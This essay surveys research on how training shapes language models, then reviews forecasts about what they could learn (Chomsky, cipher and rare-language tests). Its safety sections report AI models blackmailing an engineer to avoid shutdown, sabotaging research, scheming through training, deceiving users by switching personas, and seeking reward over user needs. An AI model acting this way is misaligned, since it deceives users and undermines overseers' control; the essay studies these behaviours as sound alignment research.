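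Those experiments are also a problem for the argument from overfitting. The networks that failed on unfamiliar questions were usually close to perfect on new sentences of familiar kinds, so they had not overfitted. They had learned a general rule, but it was the linear one. Good generalisation therefore shows, as Belrose and Pope say, that training favours some rules over others, but not that it favours the ones developers want. A schemer would also pass this test, because it would behave well on new examples that resembled those in training.

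Appeals to simplicity don't settle the question. Training may favour simple goals, and a schemer's goal can be very simple because the model can work out for itself how to behave in training. But a schemer has to do that extra reasoning every time, and Carlsmith thinks this matters more. Linguists have the same difficulty, because which grammar is simplest depends on how much of the language it has to describe and in what notation. Evidence about what training favours would be much more useful than a better measure of simplicity.

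### Stories about AI

Researchers can get such evidence by changing the pretraining text and seeing how the assistant changes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most material about AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced serious choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

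They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and asked what it would do as an AI assistant. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the assistant's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what people intend for such systems.

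| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI made a large difference, even in scenarios that none of them described. They also had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, perhaps because a model that wasn't trained on text about such choices has little to generalize from. Documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that didn't extend to the other scenarios. The web already contains many such stories, so adding more may have made little difference.

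All four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Pretraining therefore still affected behaviour after post-training. In the main experiment, the model trained on descriptions of malign AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, although Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such descriptions make the finished assistant worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily if the model has learned to represent it. They did find lasting harm when they added the documents only near the end of pretraining.

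Timing mattered for the good examples too. After post-training, a model that had read documents about well-behaved AI only in a final billion tokens chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that had read about ten times as many of them throughout. The order of evidence makes no difference in Bayes' rule, so a forecaster who relied on it alone would have missed this effect.

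The scenarios test which action a model picks from a list, and these models were too weak for realistic tests of how they would act. Each version also had only one training run. The BERT experiments showed that identically trained copies of a network can differ widely on unfamiliar examples, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence. The fall to 9 per cent is much less likely to be due to chance.

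### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

The training examples fitted at least two rules, "put security flaws in code" and "be malicious". Because every example was a programming request, both rules predicted the flaws, and more examples of the same kind could not have ruled out either one. Most people would probably have expected the model to learn the narrower rule about code.

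The persona view explains why the model might learn the broad one. Suppose a conscientious programmer puts an unrequested flaw in one program in 100, and a malicious programmer does so in one in two. Each flawed program favours the malicious character by 50 to 1, so two of them would overturn initial odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the conscientious one. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would provide it, so the example favours neither. These numbers are invented, and real training moves in much smaller steps. But the predicted contrast does occur, because models did not become broadly misaligned when researchers added such a request to the training prompts and left the code the same.

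Marks and colleagues describe a study in which Miles Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. In pretraining text, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The training apparently made an existing kind of character more prominent rather than creating malice from nothing.

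However, characters can explain many different outcomes. Someone who writes insecure code might be malicious, careless or joking, and the view doesn't predict which of these the model will favour. Marks and colleagues set out their version after most of these results had been published, and it is easier to explain known results than to predict them. A better character in pretraining doesn't necessarily protect the assistant either. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

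### Good behaviour and reasons for it

If training on bad examples in one area can affect behavior in others, training on good examples might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that this depends on the examples. They worked mainly with older Claude models, which sometimes took extreme actions in fictional tests. In one test, the model read company emails and learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. Other tests offered chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

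Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong helped surprisingly little. Training on responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values worked much better, as did training on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
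| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the assistant took no action, but the model trained on it also did best in a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test mostly improved results on that test. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the two methods equally good.

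A character who passes up a chance to blackmail someone might be principled, or might not have considered it. Explaining why blackmail would be wrong is stronger evidence of principle, so the persona view fits these results well. It also fits the finding that misalignment fell further when the researchers put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training. Behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of principle than behaving well without it.

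However, the quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each response to match its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that models fall back on pretraining where post-training has gaps. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests required the model to act by itself. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another machine. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail.

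### Is there anything behind the persona?

If the Assistant's goals explain everything an AI assistant does, developers only have to get one character right. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether those goals do explain everything. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. People often picture this agent as a shoggoth (a tentacled monster) wearing a friendly mask.

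They also describe a possibility in between, in which post-training teaches the model when to switch characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both solutions fit the training perfectly. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is dishonest, so checking the characters for dishonesty would miss the deception.

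An experiment with coin flips tested whether a model shows preferences outside the Assistant's lines. A user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, such as solving a probability problem if it lands heads and planning a mass poisoning if it lands tails. The model then continues the user's sentence about how the coin landed. In this example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, with the tasks sometimes swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred as an assistant. The pretrained model it came from typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent.

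This is some of the most direct evidence on whether prediction alone gives a model goals, and it suggests that the lean came from post-training. But the researchers chose tasks that the finished assistant liked or disliked, so they would have missed any preference the pretrained model had for something else. The result also doesn't show that there is another agent behind the post-trained one, because the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text the model writes.

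### When training rewards results

Reinforcement learning changes the objective, because it strengthens whatever earned a high score, whether or not any person would have done it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, expects this difference to produce different motives. In pretraining, predicting what a person would write and writing it are the same act, so the model picks up people's habits and scruples along with their skills, even scruples that don't help it succeed. When a system instead learns from results, a scruple survives only if it doesn't reduce reward or if the reward specifically protects it. Byrnes expects imitation to yield roughly human motives, and enough reinforcement learning to yield a system that cares about outcomes and little else.

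Networks that started from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go entirely from reward, so whatever goal-directedness they have can't come from human characters. Today's assistants, however, start from a pretrained model. Marks and colleagues expect further training to reuse the characters the model has already learned, because that is easier than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They saw no sign that the persona view predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they accept that this could change as developers use more reinforcement learning.

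Training on more varied tasks should favour strategies that work in all of them, and seeking reward is one such strategy. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on grammar, variety led networks to apply a general rule to sentence structures they had not seen, and it was the rule the researchers hoped for. In reinforcement learning, however, "do what the grader rewards" may be more general than "do what the user needs", because it works even in tasks that reward the wrong thing.

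Whether a good character survives this pressure probably depends on how often reward and character conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so reward and character rarely conflicted. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

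## Which predictions about language models have come true?

Many predictions about what language models could learn are now old enough to check, unlike most forecasts about the goals of AI systems. Some forecasters based their predictions about learning on the training task, and others on the data or the kind of learner.

### "Too stubborn to talk to"

In their *New York Times* essay of March 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull based their prediction on the kind of learner a language model is. They argued that a program that finds statistical patterns in text has no grammar and no explanations, so its predictions will always be superficial, however well it is engineered. For example, they expected that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to other people, whereas English speakers take it to mean that other people can't talk to John.

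In "John is too stubborn to talk to", John is the person others would be talking to. An obvious analogy gives the wrong reading. Dropping the object from "John ate an apple" leaves "John ate", which means that he ate something or other. By analogy, dropping "Bill" from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" should mean that John won't talk to someone or other. Chomsky had used this comparison since the 1980s to argue that children can't learn such sentences by analogy.

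The forecast was wrong, since current assistants explain the sentence correctly. That alone is weak evidence, because the essay and the many replies to it spread both the sentence and its explanation across the web. PoSH-Bench, the test of disputed constructions, provides better evidence. Some of its sentences also require a model to link a word to an empty position, and GPT-5.4 got more than 90 per cent of those right.

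The prediction that language models would learn impossible languages as easily as real ones was roughly right for reversed text and counting rules, but wrong for scrambled text.

Their broadest claim was that such programs can describe and predict but not explain. Mathematics is a reasonable test of this, because a proof has to establish that something must be true. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). So the essay was wrong about what models would achieve, although the article adds that it is still unclear what they are doing when they "reason".

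The essay's other conclusion was that we can learn little about human language from these programs. That conclusion could be right even though the forecasts failed, because a system might pass every test of grammar and still learn in a way no child does.

### Do the models refute Chomsky?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued the opposite in 2023, in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language*. His evidence was that models already wrote fluent, grammatical text, although they had learned from data with a general-purpose network and no built-in grammar. He concluded that trained models are theories of language and that they refute Chomsky's.

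Others had drawn similar conclusions from much simpler systems. Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais argued in 1997 that a statistical method for comparing word meanings counted against nativism, because it could acquire word knowledge on the scale of a child's growing vocabulary (recounted in Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

The linguist Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi in 2023 that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition, and developed the argument with Danny Fox in 2024. One objection is that linguists distinguish what speakers know from what they do, which includes making slips. Another is that a language model provides only probabilities, but an unlikely sentence can still be grammatical. Katzir also pointed out grammatical distinctions that the models of the time got wrong.

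Chomsky argued in 1957 that a statistical model could judge the unlikely sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to be as remote from English as "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how this argument grew into the view that nobody could learn grammar from data alone.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) is in effect a large modern test of the 1957 argument. It rebuilds all 67 kinds of minimal pair in BLiMP with words of different frequencies. The rarest words occur between once in 6 million words and once in 60 million, in sentences such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" (the ungrammatical version has "these"). From the most common words to the rarest, the average log probability per word across the seven base models compared fell by 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less likely if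 the logarithms are natural. But the models' accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, from between 76 and 79 per cent.

Fox and Katzir are therefore right that probability is not the same as grammaticality, but probabilities still contain information about grammar, which minimal pairs can reveal. The small losses came mostly where models had to know something about one particular word, for example that "lug" has a passive and "loll" doesn't ("were lugged by the gasman", but not "were lolled by the gasman"). Agreement between words held up or even improved slightly. Models have to learn facts about a rare word from the few sentences that contain it, whereas they can apply general rules learned from other words.

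The failures Katzir listed are a weaker objection now than in 2023, because later models handle many of the disputed constructions. Piantadosi was right about what a general learner can do with enough text, but his conclusion goes too far, because this doesn't show how children learn syntax. Millière and Buckner think that language models cast doubt on the claim that syntax can't be learned from data even in principle, but that the models don't directly challenge the poverty of the stimulus argument, which is about the data a child gets.

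An even older forecast in this tradition comes from René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that no machine could arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. Millière and Buckner report that models now converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi (2024) defends a stricter standard that Chomsky drew from Descartes. It requires speech that, like people's, is not caused by the speaker's surroundings, has no fixed limit, and is still appropriate. Carchidi argues that language models neither reproduce this ability nor explain it. But he also thinks the ability as a whole is beyond scientific explanation, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to meet the standard.

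### Working out errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked where language models should make more mistakes, rather than what they can't do. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) R. Thomas McCoy had also led the 2020 experiments on English questions. Biologists reason similarly to the 2023 paper when they expect birds that hide seeds to have good spatial memory.

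The method begins with three facts about a model: its training task is to predict the next word, its training text comes from the internet, and it is a neural network, which only approximates the probabilities it needs. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from these facts:

- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex, because they have seen more examples.
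- They will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
- They will sometimes do better when the input is likely, but this will matter less.

The second prediction is the least obvious. By Bayes' rule, the most probable answer to an input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose the task is to decode a message. Only one answer could have produced the coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other answer, and it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. But a network estimates the first factor imperfectly. Say it estimates that the coded text is 50 times as likely to come from the right answer as from some wrong one. If the two answers are equally common, the right one wins by 50 to 1. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times as common, it wins by 20 to 1. (These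 numbers are invented.)

McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "Well" becomes "Ygnn". People use a shift of 13 on web forums to hide spoilers, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea. The other shifts are rare. They told GPT-4 which shift to undo and gave it an example:

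| Shift | In web text | Messages decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | 82% |
| 2 | Rare | 2% |
| 3 | Common | 76% |
| 13 | Most common | 51% |
| Any other | Rare | Under 3% |

A person who could decode text with each letter shifted by 1 or 3 places in the alphabet could also decode a shift of 2. GPT-4 decoded one sentence shifted by 2 as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." The correct answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it."

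With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the correct answers were ordinary sentences from news reports, but only 13 per cent when they were improbable strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". Its wrong answers were often more probable than the correct ones.

Other tasks showed the same preference for the common version:

| Common task | Rare task | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
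|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |

The first calculation in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which are mentioned about equally often in web text. It scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending, so its poor result for reverse alphabetical order probably isn't due to a general difficulty with sorting backwards.

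The method predicts some differences better than others. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that the type of document matters, since forum posts use a shift of 13 without explaining it. They published the predictions together with the results, so later models provide a stricter test of the method.

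### What changed with reasoning models

The first such test came a year later with o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two main effects changed in different ways.

The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original tests but came back when the tasks were harder. For instance, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when they all began with "i" and it had to compare later letters. It also used more tokens on some rare tasks even when it got them right. It scored 100 per cent on joining first letters and 99.9 per cent on joining second letters, but used far more tokens on second letters.

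On the cipher task, o1 did much better than GPT-4 overall, but its accuracy depended at least as much on the probability of the answer. o1 decoded 92 per cent of the messages with the most probable answers and 47 per cent of those with the least probable, a gap of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

A retest by Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found something similar in GPT-4o, which has no special training in reasoning but wrote out its letter substitutions when decoding. They used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words:

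| GPT-4o, decoding | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-4o could decode ciphers with rare shifts that GPT-4 could not, but it still did much worse when the answer was improbable. Musawi and Lu suggest that it had memorised how common words look when encoded. The result also fits the explanation from Bayes' rule, because knowledge of English can help correct a decoding mistake in an English word but not in a nonsense word.

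Two reasoning models showed the preference for likely text in their written reasoning. Alibaba's QwQ-32B repeatedly flagged the nonsense words it decoded as possible errors because they looked wrong, and it ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek's R1 also flagged possible errors in the one nonsense message the researchers gave it, but decoded it correctly.

Musawi and Lu also had GPT-4o write a program for each cipher. Every program gave the right answer when they ran it, whatever the shift or the text. A program applies the rule exactly, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how likely the answer is.

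### Rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested whether a programming language's rarity limits how well models can use it. Five models were given 80 problems to solve in deliberately odd languages, such as Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Public projects in these languages are at least 340 times rarer than projects in Python. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2 per cent in any of the odd languages. Worked examples hardly helped, and Sharma and Chopra interpret the results as a real limit on capability.

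The comparison doesn't isolate rarity as well as the cipher experiments did, because these languages are also hard by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. The ceiling also depended on the set-up. A follow-up the same year, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, tested six models on four of the five languages, as agents that could edit files and run code. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that, on average, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 per cent of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 per cent and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 was also one of the five models in the first study.

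The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the rare language instead of writing it directly, and their scores dropped sharply when the researchers forbade this. The models still worked better in a common language than in a rare one, but the best of them got around this by working mostly in the common one. Weaker models gained much less from the same tools. The six agents' scores differed by at most 6.6 percentage points on a standard programming test and by up to 88 points on this one.

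So sensitivity to frequency has shrunk on easy tasks and nearly vanished where a strong model can write a program. It still shows up in harder problems, improbable answers, longer reasoning and weaker models. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why errors were easier to forecast than limits

The successful forecasts compared two cases. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a later version of their paper that tested five models. In it, they stress that they predict one case will be harder for a model than another, not that the model can't handle the harder one. A better model doesn't refute such a forecast if its remaining mistakes fall where the forecast predicted. These forecasts help people decide which answers to check, but they don't predict how many will be wrong. Once accuracy is close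 to 100 per cent, only less direct signs, such as the number of tokens the model uses, can still confirm them.

A forecast that a model can't learn something has to rule out every way of learning it. The following three forecasts identified real difficulties but underestimated the ways around them. In 1957, Chomsky didn't allow for how much a statistical learner can generalize from familiar sentences to new ones. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment couldn't give useful advice about fending off a bear with sticks because it had read only two people's messages, whereas a large model has been trained on a lot of text about bears and sticks. Sharma and Chopra tried several ways of helping the models but didn't let them write a program in another language.

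Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they argue that because a model is trained to predict tokens, it does nothing else and so can't reason. They overlook later training and mistake the training objective for a full description of what the system does. McCoy and colleagues started from the same objective but used it only to predict the direction of a model's errors.

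"Embers of Autoregression" was less successful in predicting how much each stage of training matters. The 2023 paper left post-training out of its analysis, partly on the conjecture that pretraining shapes a model more because it is much longer. A year later, o1's extra training in reasoning seemed to have closed most of the performance gap between common and rare tasks. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to show what closed the gap, but the length of a training stage now looks like a poor guide to its effect.
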